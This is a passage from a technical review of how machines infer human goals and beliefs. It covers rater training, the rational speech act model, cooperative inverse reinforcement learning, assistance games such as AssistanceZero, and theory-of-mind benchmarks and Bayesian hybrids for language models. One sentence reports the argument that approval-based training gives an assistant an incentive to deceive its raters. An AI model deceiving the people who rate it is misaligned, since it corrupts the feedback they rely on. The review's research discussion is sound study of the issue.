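| Changed the question, game with chance | Regret | 10 / 10 | Not reliably | Mixed |

Showing raters the quantity is only a proof of concept, because it requires the reward function that the method is supposed to find. Training raters is more practical but can tire them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues think fatigue explains why training in regret did not carry over to a different game, though the control group there already followed regret fairly closely. Changing the question takes almost no effort, but its effects were small and sometimes unintended. In the game with chance, the question meant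 to encourage raters to judge by change in expected return also moved their answers towards regret.

Most of the groups were small. The tests also treat each person's roughly 50 answers as independent, which they are not, so the results are probably less certain than the p-values indicate. The researchers judged the improvement in learned rewards by looking at graphs. In the row where training made the rewards worse, participants did follow partial return more closely, and the researchers attribute the worse rewards to partial return's identifiability problems. Even answers that fit a model perfectly are of little use if the model discards information the learner needs.

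Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that their methods change how people express preferences but not the underlying reward function. This is plausible in the delivery game, because the rules fixed the rewards and participants had no stake in the van. "Which path do you prefer?" could mean the path with the better result or the path with the better driving, and telling people which is meant improves the measurement. Answers to both versions of the question can also be useful together. For example, preferring a winning lottery ticket to a losing one shows that the person wants the money, and preferring not to buy a ticket shows that the gamble is a bad one.

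The claim is harder to defend when raters judge things they care about. People may construct some preferences when asked, so training raters to ignore how an outcome came about could change what they conclude as well as how they report it. For example, a rater who thinks a doctor was reckless might learn to approve because the patient happened to recover. Her answers would fit partial return better but would no longer express her objection to recklessness. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite findings that raters who know their answers will train an AI system sometimes override their own judgements to teach it the norms they think it should follow.

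A study could test whether training only improves measurement by asking trained and untrained raters the same questions in a form the training did not cover, such as which of two finished systems they would rather use. If so, both groups should choose alike and prefer the system that learned from the trained raters. The delivery experiments could not test this because all the participants had learned the same reward function beforehand.

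## Teaching and assistance when the person knows they are being interpreted

Raters who know that their answers will train a machine sometimes answer in order to teach it. Most of the models so far, however, assume that a person acts as if nobody were learning from her. If she takes the observer into account, she also uses her words and actions to communicate. An observer who knows this can infer more from them, but one who wrongly thinks she is communicating can infer too much.

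### From "some" to "not all"

If Alice says that some of the apples are red, Bob will usually conclude that not all of them are, although her sentence would still be true if they were. Michael Frank and Noah Goodman proposed the *rational speech act* model of such inferences in 2012. It has three parts:

- A literal listener assumes only that the sentence is true.
- A speaker chooses a sentence that would help a literal listener find out the truth.
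- A pragmatic listener applies Bayes' rule to that speaker.

The speaker follows the Boltzmann formula. The utility of a sentence is the logarithm of the probability that a literal listener would assign to the truth after hearing it, so she chooses each sentence in proportion to that probability raised to the power β.

Suppose there are two equally likely possibilities, β is 1, and Alice can say either "some" or "all".

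| | If some but not all are red | If all are red |
|---|---|---|
| Probability a literal listener gives this after "some" | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Probability a literal listener gives this after "all" | 0 | 1 |
| Probability that Alice says "some" | 1 | 0.33 |
| Probability a pragmatic listener gives this after "some" | 0.75 | 0.25 |

If all the apples are red, "all" is twice as helpful as "some", so Alice says it twice as often. Bob therefore hears "some" three times as often when only some are red as when all are, and the probability he gives to "not all" rises to 0.75. If β is 3, that probability rises to 0.90. If β stays at 1 but Alice chooses her words for a pragmatic listener, and Bob knows this, it rises to 0.83.

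The inference also depends on what Alice knows. If she has looked at only half of the apples, she cannot truthfully say "all", so "some" is little evidence about the rest. Bob needs a model of her beliefs as well as her choice of words. (Inverse reward design interprets a written reward in much the same way.)

### A reward that only one player knows

Actions can be messages too. Someone teaching a robot to make coffee might explain each step and show it where the spare coffee is, which would be a waste of time if she only wanted a cup. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning has no place for such behaviour, because it assumes that people do the task efficiently. They instead define a game for two players, a human and a robot:

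1. Chance sets the starting state and the reward parameters θ, which describe what the human wants.
2. The human sees θ. The robot knows only how likely each θ was.
3. At each step, both players see the state, act, and see what the other did.
4. Both receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where a_H and a_R are their actions.

The robot earns reward when the human gets her coffee, but not when it gets coffee for itself. Because they share this reward, she has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) attributes the term "cooperative" to the human's incentive to act informatively.

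The best way to teach can differ from the best way to do the task. In one example, a woman and a robot make office supplies. She goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot can then make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ. At first, the robot assigns equal probability to every θ from 0 to 1.

Suppose θ is 0.49. If she ignores the robot, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expects this infers only that θ is below 0.5, so it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, she gets 1.00, but the robot infers that she likes both about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore lowers the value of her own output by 0.02 but raises the value of the robot's by 4.1.

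She should therefore make one of each whenever θ is between 0.446 and 0.554, although without the robot she would do so only if θ were exactly 0.5. If the robot expects this, its best choices stay the same, so neither player can gain by changing only their own policy. Such a pair of policies is an *equilibrium*.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot can play its part in a best possible pair by keeping track of the current state and its beliefs about θ, without remembering everything that has happened. This makes the best pair much easier to compute than in most games with private information, though it can still be very hard. For larger problems, they approximate the human's teaching by having her choose the path ξ with the highest

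φ(ξ) · θ − η ‖φ_θ − φ(ξ)‖²

The first term is the reward along the path. The second penalises a path whose feature totals, φ(ξ), differ from φ_θ, the totals the robot would expect of someone with her reward. The weight η sets how much reward she is willing to give up to teach.

On a map with two good areas, a simulated expert went straight to the better one and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the other. A simulated teacher visited both. In tests with 500 randomly chosen rewards, the robot inferred the rewards more accurately from the teacher than from the expert, and then behaved better. No people took part, so these tests show only that teaching helps if people do it as the formula describes.

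### Mistaking a doer for a teacher

A robot may not know whether someone is teaching it. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask whether it does more harm to wrongly assume that a person is teaching or to wrongly assume that she isn't. A *literal* person just does the task, and a literal robot assumes that she does. A *pedagogic* person chooses actions to inform a literal robot, and a pedagogic robot assumes that she does.

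In their example, a robot knows that it may walk on the pavement but not whether it may walk on the grass. Where grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to use either, while a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. If the robot sees someone take the pavement, a literal robot, which assumes the person is literal, raises the probability that grass is forbidden from 0.5 to 0.67. A pedagogic robot, which assumes the person is pedagogic, raises it from 0.5 to 1, because a pedagogic person would have used the grass if it were allowed. If the person was just walking home and not trying to teach, the pedagogic robot has become certain on weak evidence.

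Milli and Dragan prove that in any game where both players receive the same payoff, the four possible pairs rank as follows, from best to worst (ties are possible):

1. pedagogic person, pedagogic robot;
2. pedagogic person, literal robot;
3. literal person, literal robot;
4. literal person, pedagogic robot.

A pedagogic person paired with a pedagogic robot does at least as well as one paired with a literal robot, because a pedagogic robot is by definition the best partner for a pedagogic person. Likewise, a literal person does at least as well with a literal robot as with a pedagogic one, because a literal robot is by definition the best partner for a literal person. When the robot is literal, a pedagogic person does at least as well as a literal person, under the assumption that teaching a literal robot never makes things worse.

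"Literal or Pedagogic Human?" (Milli and Dragan, 2019) concludes that it is safer for a robot to assume a person is literal than to assume the person is teaching it. This follows if "safer" means having the better worst case. But a robot cannot choose whom it works with, so the loss from a wrong assumption is the difference between how well it does and how well it would have done with the same person under the right assumption. The paper's ranking of the four combinations of person and assumption does not compare those losses. For example, the robot's payoff could be 10 with a teacher it treats as a teacher, 5 with a teacher it treats as literal, 4 with a literal person it treats as literal, and 3 with a literal person it treats as a teacher. Treating a teacher as literal would then lose 5, while treating a literal person as a teacher would lose only 1.

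The evidence from real people supports them better. Milli and Dragan used data from an experiment by Mark Ho and colleagues, in which 60 people crossed grids with three colours of tile. Each colour was either safe or lost the participant 2 points, so there were eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned points only for their own route. Others knew that a learner would watch them and that they would also receive the learner's points.

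The pedagogic robot did significantly worse with literal participants than the literal robot did with participants who were trying to teach. Surprisingly, the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic one with participants who were trying to teach, though this difference was not statistically significant.

One reason may be that some people who try to teach do not do it the way the model predicts. The pedagogic model fit only 70 per cent of the teachers better than the literal model did. But when Milli and Dragan simulated a population with the same mix of teachers, the pedagogic robot still inferred the right reward 90 per cent of the time, more often than the literal robot. Real teachers must therefore also differ from the model in ways the researchers did not identify.

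A mixture of the two models predicted the teachers' actions far better than either model alone, but using it did not improve the pedagogic robot's inferences. Milli and Dragan prove that one model can predict actions better than another and still be worse for inferring their hidden causes. In their proof's example, this happens because the observer considers two causes equally likely, although one produces six of the nine actions. With a prior that matched the data, the better predictor would also make the better inferences.

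### Combining actions and instructions

People who want help usually ask for it, but their requests can be ambiguous. "Can you pass me the red key?" could refer to any of three red keys, though a helper who has seen where the speaker is going may know which one she needs. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, built an assistant called CLIPS that makes this kind of inference. Its human model works as follows:

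1. The person has a goal and plans what both she and the assistant should do, with Boltzmann-rational errors.
2. She carries out her own part of the plan.
3. She may also mention a few important steps. A language model estimates how likely she would be to express those steps in the words she used.

The assistant then infers her goal g and her plan π together:

P(g, π | actions, words) ∝ P(g, π) × Π P(uₜ | sₜ, π) P(aₜ | sₜ, π)

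The product runs over time steps t, where uₜ is what she says (if anything) and aₜ is what she does. The formula leaves out the assistant's own actions because an assistant that had not yet moved might otherwise take its inactivity as evidence that she had a goal she could reach without help. The assistant uses the inferred probabilities to choose the action with the lowest expected cost.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 puzzles in which a person needs keys to reach one of four gems, and on 25 household tasks. In one household task, a woman puts three plates on a table and asks for "the forks and knives", and the assistant has to work out that she wants three of each. The table shows the results for the puzzles.

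| What the assistant uses | Probability given to the true goal | Length of the resulting plan (CLIPS = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Actions and instruction (CLIPS) | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Instruction only | 0.55 | 1.26 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 1.68 |

One hundred people also judged the puzzles, with 50 judging each. Their average judgements correlated with those of CLIPS at 0.93 for the person's goal and 0.96 for how to help. OpenAI's GPT-4V did worst, but it dates from 2023 and saw only the last frame of each animation, so current models might do better.

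These results are good evidence that CLIPS interprets requests much as people do. They are weaker evidence that it would help a real person, because the tests of its helpfulness used a simulated person who followed the kind of joint plan that CLIPS assumes. CLIPS also cannot plan to ask a question when it is unsure.

### Helping to build an unseen house

CLIPS checks every possible goal, which is practical with four gems but not with houses in the game Minecraft. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) created a building task with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The person can see a plan of the house, but the assistant cannot. They share a score, gaining 1 point for each block either of them correctly places or removes and losing 1 for each mistake. Researchers now call shared-reward games of this kind *assistance games*.

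A standard reinforcement learning method failed at this task. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates inference from action. A neural network estimates which type of block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. A search method adapted from AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go, then uses these estimates to simulate the results of the assistant's possible actions.

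Training the assistant required a simulated person, so Laidlaw and colleagues compared several, including one that maximised reward with some randomness, much like a Boltzmann-rational agent. The table shows how much of a house each simulated person finished alone.

| Builder | After 5 minutes | After 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises reward | 96% | 99% |
| Imitates recorded people | 17% | 41% |
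| Combines imitation with planning | 44% | 75% |
| Real people | 42% | 80% |

The imitators, which learned from only 18 recorded sessions with five people, predicted individual actions well, but their small errors accumulated. When paired with the full range of simulated people, assistants trained with reward-maximising builders did worst and those trained with the combined method did best.

Sixteen people then built a house alone, with AssistanceZero, with an expert human helper, and with an assistant trained to imitate such a helper. On a five-point scale, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1, the human expert's at 4.0 and the imitator's at 1.7. They also placed and removed significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. Participants were impressed by how it learned from corrections, such as when it built the walls too high and removed the other extra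 blocks after the person removed one.

The imitator was a weak competitor because it had few recordings of human helpers to learn from, and the study did not include an assistant trained with RLHF. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that assistance games remove the incentive to deceive, because the assistant's reward depends on the true goal instead of a rater's approval. In the building task, the reward can depend on the true goal because the training program has access to the plan of the house. An assistant for everyday problems would need some other way to score success, and many people would not have a finished plan or even know what they wanted.

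### Teammates who are also guessing

In the assistance game, only the assistant has to infer a goal, but new teammates may each have to infer what the other wants. An observer who ignores this can misread them both. Suppose a medic waits by a door because she thinks her partner is bringing out a victim. An observer who doesn't account for that belief may conclude that she does not care about the victims.

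*Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning* (Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath, 2023) infers each teammate's reward function in two stages. It starts with a list of *profiles*, reward functions that a teammate might plausibly have, such as one that favours searching and another that favours treating victims. The first stage uses Bayes' rule to estimate which profile each person would have attributed to the other at every step. The second runs maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning for each person separately, simulating the teammate according to that person's changing beliefs about them.

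In a simulated search-and-rescue task for two players, the method recovered the players' rewards whether or not they knew each other's goals. The results were good when the list of profiles included goals close to the teammate's real ones, but the algorithm failed to converge when the list included opposite goals. The method therefore requires the researcher to know roughly what teammates might want.

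*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale et al., 2026) uses a language model for a similar inference. A person and a robot build a structure from nine pieces, and each knows only how it should look from their own side. For each view the person might have, the language model predicts what she would do, compares this with what she did, and updates the view's probability. Ordinary code checks that the robot's next move is physically possible.

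Five graduate students tried the robot with and without this inference. On average, they finished in 5.2 steps with it and 6.4 without it, and rated their trust at 84.9 with it and 81.1 without it. The differences are in the expected direction, but with five participants they could easily be due to chance.

### When people do not play their part

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning finds the best pair of policies for a person and a robot, but an engineer can program only the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that making both follow an agreed policy is clearly infeasible in practice, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that equilibrium solutions may require too much of people.

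Mangalindan and colleagues also trained two policies together by reinforcement learning. In simulation, the two finished the structure every time, in five steps on average. When one of them was paired with a planner based on a language model, the pair failed in all ten attempts, although two such planners succeeded together in 60 per cent of theirs. Only one of the five students finished the task with a robot that used the trained policy, and the other four gave up in frustration. The two policies had apparently learned to rely on habits that no other partner shared.

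One response is to estimate how deeply each person reasons about the others. Tian, Tomizuka and Sun (2021), in *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games*, do this for drivers, using the same levels of reasoning as in the example of the runner and the pursuer. The method infers each driver's level k along with the rewards:

P(k | actions so far) ∝ P(latest action | k) × P(k | earlier actions)

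This method explained behaviour in real driving data better than one that decided in advance which driver would lead and which would follow. That may not mean it inferred the drivers' rewards more accurately, since Milli and Dragan's mixed model also predicted behaviour better without improving the inferred rewards. Tian and colleagues could not check this because the drivers' true rewards are unknown.

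CLIPS and AssistanceZero avoid computing an equilibrium by fixing a human model and looking for the assistant's best response to it. This makes the problem manageable, and the Minecraft study shows it can work with real people, but the assistant depends on the human model staying accurate. People may change how they act as they get used to an assistant. For instance, someone who notices that AssistanceZero copies her corrections might start removing one block and waiting for it to remove the rest. The recorded builders had no reason to do this with an assistant they had never worked with. Laidlaw and colleagues' participants built only one house with each assistant, so the study could not show how accurate the human model stays over longer use.

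## Neural networks and language models as observers of other minds

An assistant could keep its human model up to date by learning it from behaviour, instead of relying on an engineer to specify how beliefs and desires lead to actions. Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues tried this in 2018 with ToMnet, a neural network that observes agents moving around small grid worlds. It works in three steps:

1. It turns an agent's past episodes into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that summarises how this agent tends to behave.
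2. It makes another embedding from what the agent has done so far in the current episode.
3. It uses both embeddings and the current state to predict what the agent will do next.

ToMnet trains on many agents with different preferences and ways of planning. What it learns about agents in general works like a prior, so it can predict a new agent's behavior from only a few actions. It also passed a version of the Sally-Anne test. When objects moved while an agent couldn't see them, ToMnet predicted that the agent would head for the old location, although nobody had programmed it to represent beliefs.

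ToMnet's embeddings don't mark which numbers stand for beliefs and which for desires, so a researcher can't change a belief and see how the prediction changes. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) gives a network separate outputs for beliefs and desires. Its simulated pedestrians choose among 24 places in six categories, and may wrongly believe that some places are closed. If a pedestrian normally divides her visits among four cafés in shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, but thinks the first has closed, the simulator rescales the other three shares to 50, 33 and 17 per cent.

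The network estimates a walker's desires from her earlier walks, and her beliefs by comparing earlier walks with recent ones. It then predicts her destination using only these estimates and her current path. When the researchers replaced the estimated desires, the predictions shifted to the kinds of places that matched the new ones. Marking a place as closed in the estimated beliefs made it a less likely destination, though this effect was less consistent.

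Doering and colleagues trained the network on simulated pedestrians because training required each pedestrian's actual beliefs and desires, which only a simulation can supply. The simulated pedestrians' preferences never change. If a pedestrian stops visiting a café, the network can safely infer that she thinks it has closed, whereas a real person may have stopped liking the coffee.

### False-belief tests for language models

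In 2023 Michal Kosinski reported that recent language models could solve standard false-belief stories, such as one about a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". Tomer Ullman replied that trivial changes to the stories made the models fail. When he made the bag transparent, the model still answered that a person looking at it would expect chocolate. In 2024 James Strachan and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a wider set of tests. It matched or beat people on false beliefs and indirect requests but did worse at recognising a faux pas. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* reports that GPT-4 outperformed adults on sixth-order inferences, which extend "I think that you believe that she knows" by three more levels.

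The review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a later explanation of Ullman's results, in which many of the errors seem to come from poor knowledge of the physical world. A model that has only read about transparent bags may not work out that people can see into them, and many of the errors disappear when the story says so. In Baker and colleagues' terms, the model is wrong about what the person sees, not about how seeing changes belief. This distinction matters for the claim that language models cannot represent beliefs, but the model's prediction about the person is wrong in both cases.

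*Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that accuracy on such stories also rises with model size in the Olmo2 family. As a control, the study also asks about the character who moved the object and so knows where it is. A model that fails this question has not kept track of the story, regardless of how well it can reason about beliefs.

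Longer tasks are harder. In MMToM-QA, a 2024 benchmark by Chuanyang Jin and colleagues, a person searches an apartment for household objects, and the questions are about what the person believes and wants. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) compared people and models that received only text descriptions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

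| | True beliefs | False beliefs | Goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96 | 96 | 74 |
| GPT-4 | 97 | 12 | 34 |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 83 | 48 | 47 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92 | 50 | 51 |

GPT-4 mostly answered as if the person knew what was in the cupboards. The two newer models, which reason at length before answering, did better on false beliefs but still did far worse than people.

### Answering a question about a belief and using the belief

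A language model can correctly identify what someone believes but fail to use that belief when predicting what the person will do. In *SimpleToM* (2024), Yuling Gu and colleagues tested both abilities. In one story, Mary takes a can of crisps that contains mould to the supermarket till. The researchers asked whether she knows about the mould, whether she will pay for the crisps or report the mould, and whether paying was reasonable. Most models reliably answered the first kind of question, but GPT-4o predicted the right action only 49.5 per cent of the time and judged the action correctly only 15.3 per cent of the time. Reminding it of its answer about the character's knowledge and prompting it to reason about the character's mental state raised these figures to 93.5 and 94.7 per cent.

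Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, argue that success on benchmarks does not show that a model has a coherent causal account of how mental states produce behaviour, which theory of mind requires. They tested GPT-4o for such an account directly and concluded that it lacks core features of theory of mind. Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test*, reports that language models have particular trouble modelling their own mental states.

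*Mental World Modeling* (Fei and Zhao, 2026) tests action prediction in models newer than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. In each of 448 scenes, presented in text, pictures or video, the model chooses which of six actions a character is most likely to take next. Scores are F1, which for this task is close to the percentage of correct answers. When answering directly, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 69.6 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 68.0. Reasoning step by step raised the scores to 79.2 and 77.4, but people scored 98.5. GPT-5.6 Sol's direct answers were worst on interpersonal scenes, at 66.5, and best on scenes about objects, at 74.0.

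### Language models inside inverse planning

The food-truck model had the opposite weakness. It combined beliefs and desires correctly, but its designers had to list every hypothesis and specify how likely each action was. Hybrid systems use a language model to supply some of these hypotheses and probabilities, and Bayes' rule to combine them.

Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025), in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, adapted the food-truck task. A character starts where only a Chinese restaurant is visible, and has to walk on to find out whether a Mexican and a Japanese restaurant are open. The hybrid works as follows:

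1. The language model proposes hypotheses about the character's preferences (20 in this experiment).
2. For each hypothesis, it considers what the character can see and estimates how likely each possible move is.
3. When the character moves, ordinary code updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule, and the process repeats for the next move.

Suppose the character likes either Japanese or Chinese food best, and the two hypotheses start out equally likely. If walking past the Chinese restaurant has a probability of 0.9 when the favorite is Japanese and 0.1 when it is Chinese, the walk raises the probability of a preference for Japanese food to 0.9. If the Japanese restaurant turns out to be closed, going back for Chinese food is about equally likely under both hypotheses, so the probability stays at 0.9. If the Japanese restaurant is open, going back might have a likelihood of 0.05 when the favorite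 is Japanese and 0.9 when it is Chinese, and the probability of a preference for Japanese food falls to 0.33.

In the experiment with a closed Japanese restaurant, GPT-4o alone gave a probability of 1.2 per cent to the ranking that best explains the walk (Japanese, then Chinese, then Mexican), while the hybrid gave it 48.4 per cent. Two other prompting methods gave increasing probability to a preference for Chinese food, which the character finally ate. Over ten walks, the hybrid's answers correlated at 0.94 with those of an exact Bayesian model, while none of the simpler prompts produced a significant correlation. Doing the arithmetic in code helped some of the smaller language models most. Gelpí and colleagues did not ask people to judge these walks, so the comparison with human judgement is indirect.

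Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues' hybrid, a scalable Bayesian planner, uses a language model as the forward model, and compares two hypotheses by adding up the logarithms of the likelihood ratios over all the steps. Large models know more about the world, but small ones are cheaper to train on household behaviour. The planner therefore trains a small model and transfers the effect of its training to a large one:

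P(a) ∝ P_large(a) × P_trained(a) / P_untrained(a)

Suppose the large model gives opening the cabinet a probability of 0.2, and training raised the small model's probability for it from 0.1 to 0.3. The planner triples the large model's probability from 0.2 to 0.6. The total for all other actions falls from 0.8 to 0.62, and after rescaling, opening the cabinet has a probability of 0.49.

The training data came from the same household simulator as the test, which gives the planner an advantage over general-purpose models. But its score fell only slightly when the researchers moved the scenarios to settings such as outer space and a medieval castle. The full planner scored 81.3 per cent, compared with 69.4 for a version that used a large Llama model without help from a trained small one, so the training accounts for a good part of its success.

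Both hybrids use a structure that their designers chose. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, let the program choose which mental states to include. It starts with a minimal model and the latest moment in the story, infers an answer, and calculates the model's utility:

U = −H(answer) − α × (number of mental variables)

H is entropy, so the program favours models that give a confident answer with few variables. If a model's utility is too low, the program adds a variable, such as a goal, or includes an earlier moment.

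In one example, Kavya is arranging roses for a customer. A monkey has damaged them since she last looked, and the question is whether she believes they are fresh. The first model contains only the state of the roses, what she observes and what she believes. It doesn't determine whether she has seen the damage, so it gives each answer a probability of 0.5. The entropy is 0.693 and the penalty for the variables is 0.04, so the utility is −0.733, below the program's threshold. The program then adds her goal and action to the model. She wants a beautiful bouquet and is using these roses, which is evidence that she thinks they are fresh.

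This rule measures only a model's confidence, so a model that is confident in a wrong answer also passes the threshold. Zhang, Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the program sometimes overlooks a relevant mental state or misjudges likelihoods when several hypotheses are similar. Even so, it scored 80.9 per cent, almost as high as the 82.7 per cent for versions whose structure people had specified by hand.

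The next table compares the hybrids with language models alone, in percentages of correct answers.

| Hybrid | Test | Language model alone | Hybrid | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augmented inverse planning | MMToM-QA, goals, text | 34.0 (GPT-4) | 67.5 | 74.0 |
| Scalable planner | MMToM-QA, text | 61.5 (DeepSeek-R1) | 77.8 | 82.5 |
| Scalable planner | MMToM-QA, text and video | 44.0 (GPT-4V) | 81.3 | 93.0 |
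| AutoToM | MMToM-QA, text and video | 44.0 (GPT-4o) | 75.5 | 93.0 |
| AutoToM | Average of five benchmarks | 63.4 (GPT-4o) | 80.9 | – |

The rows for augmented inverse planning and AutoToM give the fairest comparisons, because each hybrid contains the same language model as its competitor or one of the same generation. The scalable planner contains a different model from either of its competitors. Bayesian inference did not remove every weakness. On questions about the goals of someone with a false belief, augmented inverse planning scored 46.6 per cent, barely above GPT-4's 42.7 and far below people's 76.7.

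### Simulating the scene and the minds in it

Newer language models might no longer need such help. Fei and Zhao's results suggest that they still benefit from it, though their system, MENTIS, does not use Bayes' rule. For each scene, a language model:

1. describes the physical situation and everyone's mental states;
2. works out what the character in question can see and infer;
3. separates each of the six possible actions into what the character physically does and what they mean by it;
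4. simulates how each action would change the situation and people's mental states;
5. scores each result for consistency with the character's mind, physical plausibility and social appropriateness.

Ordinary code then picks the action with the highest score. In one example, Bob is searching the living room for a gift that Alice has hidden in the closet. If she points him towards the kitchen, the gift stays in the closet, but Bob now believes it may be in the kitchen. A simulation that tracked only objects would omit this change in Bob's belief, which is the purpose of Alice's gesture.

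| Method | Average of eight models | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options only, without the story | 31.3 | 33.2 | 29.7 |
| Direct answer | 63.3 | 69.6 | 56.9 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 74.6 | 79.2 | 68.0 |
| Most common of six reasoned answers | 77.9 | 83.6 | 73.2 |
| MENTIS | 87.9 | 90.7 | 84.9 |
| MENTIS without mental states | 75.8 | 80.1 | 68.6 |
| MENTIS without the physical situation | 71.4 | 78.0 | 65.4 |

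Leaving out mental states lowers the average by 12.1 points, to about the level of ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Leaving out the physical situation lowers it by even more, which fits the explanation of Ullman's transparent-bag example. MENTIS improved GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 26.4 points on interpersonal scenes and by 14.0 on scenes about objects.

Fei and Zhao argue that extra computation does not explain the gain, because MENTIS also beats six reasoned answers. But MENTIS simulates physical and mental results for all six actions, in addition to its other steps, so it probably uses more computation than the six answers do. Fei and Zhao also wrote the benchmark and annotated its scenes with the same categories of mental state that MENTIS uses, so a test by other researchers would be stronger evidence.

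To locate the remaining errors, Fei and Zhao replaced parts of GPT-5.6 Sol's work with human annotations. Correct descriptions of the initial situation and mental states raised the score from 90.7 to 93.5, still 5 points below people, so knowing what everyone believes and wants wasn't enough to predict every action. Correct simulations of each action's results raised the score to 94.2. Fei and Zhao conclude that simulation is the main bottleneck, but the difference between the two improvements is only about three scenes.

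MENTIS is also an odd model of behaviour, because it scores actions for social appropriateness and rules out unsafe or illegal ones, while people are sometimes rude, reckless or dishonest. A system built on the assumption that people behave well may predict most everyday actions correctly and still infer the wrong preferences for someone who behaves badly, by treating a norm as that person's own desire.

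### Inferring what people have not said they want

The story in a benchmark question usually determines the answer. In preference learning, a machine often has to infer what a person wants without being told, and that person may be the only one who can say whether it is right. Gelpí and colleagues tried a simple version of this problem, in which Carol is planning a surprise party for her colleague Alice. Carol cannot ask what food Alice likes, so she watches what Alice chooses on four occasions. Alice chooses Thai food once, and three times illness, location or a lack of options keeps her from eating what she likes.

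The hybrid gave a combined probability of 0.37 to two of Alice's real preferences, Thai and Indian food. GPT-4o alone gave them 0.05, and gave 0.62 to a preference for plain or comforting food. The hybrid did better because its language model could use common-sense knowledge to estimate that an ill person would choose something plain whatever her usual tastes. Without the language model, a designer would have to anticipate each such circumstance. But Alice was a language model, so the experiment does not show how well the method infers a real person's tastes.

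Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation*, compared inferences about people with what those people reported about themselves. They used records of real Amazon shopping sessions, along with the shoppers' interviews, attitude surveys and personality tests. For each action, a language model reconstructs what else was on the page and suggests several beliefs that could explain the choice. It then combines the beliefs from many actions into a description of the shopper. The researchers used these descriptions to predict the shoppers' next actions, attitudes to shopping, personality scores and purchases in held-out product categories.

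Descriptions inferred from behaviour did at least as well as those based on interviews, and considering several interpretations was essential for predicting personality. This is encouraging evidence that a model can learn more from clicks than which product comes next. But a survey of someone's attitude to shopping doesn't show whether they wanted a particular product. The method also produces explanations without calculating explicit likelihoods, so its success isn't evidence for Bayesian hybrids in particular. And if people partly infer their own attitudes, as Carruthers argues, the model's descriptions may agree with a survey because the model and the shopper drew the same inference from the same behaviour.

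*Mind2Dialogue* (2026) trains language models on conversations with simulated users, then tests whether they can answer questions about beliefs and apply what a user has told them to a later request. Wang (2026) reports in *Beyond Large Language Models* that a system simulating how a person's mental states develop improved the inference of implicit mental states by 16.6 percentage points. Neither result shows that the systems identify wants that real users would confirm.

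Both Chen and colleagues and Gelpí and colleagues warn that language models can rely on stereotypes. This matters most for preferences people haven't stated, because the answer depends more on the prior when there is less evidence. Suppose a language model assigns a prior probability of 0.05 to the hypothesis that a retired man wants heavy-metal records. Even if his browsing is four times as likely under that hypothesis as otherwise, the posterior is only 0.17. A shop that relied on this estimate would recommend something else, although it could settle the matter by asking him.

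## Where language models represent beliefs and desires

A language model's answers show which beliefs and desires it attributes to people, but not how it arrives at them. If researchers can download a model, they can examine the numbers it computes before it answers, and change those numbers to see how the answer changes. They can then investigate whether a model that correctly predicts where Sally will look has represented her belief or found the answer another way.

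### Probes, patching and steering

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called *activations*, for every token. Components called *attention heads* copy information from earlier tokens to later ones.

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that takes activations as its input. If x is a list of activations, the probe computes

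P(yes) = σ(w · x + b)

where σ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry formula. Training finds the weights w and the constant b that best predict some label, such as whether Sally believes the marble is in the basket. If the probe also works on new stories, the activations contain information about her belief in an easily accessible form.

*Activation patching* copies activations from one run of the model into another. For example, a researcher can run the model on a story in which Sally sees Ann move the marble, then copy some of the activations into a run in which she doesn't. If the model's answer about where Sally will look changes from the basket to the box, those activations affect the answer.

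*Steering* adds a direction v to the activations while the model is running, with a strength α:

x′ = x + αv

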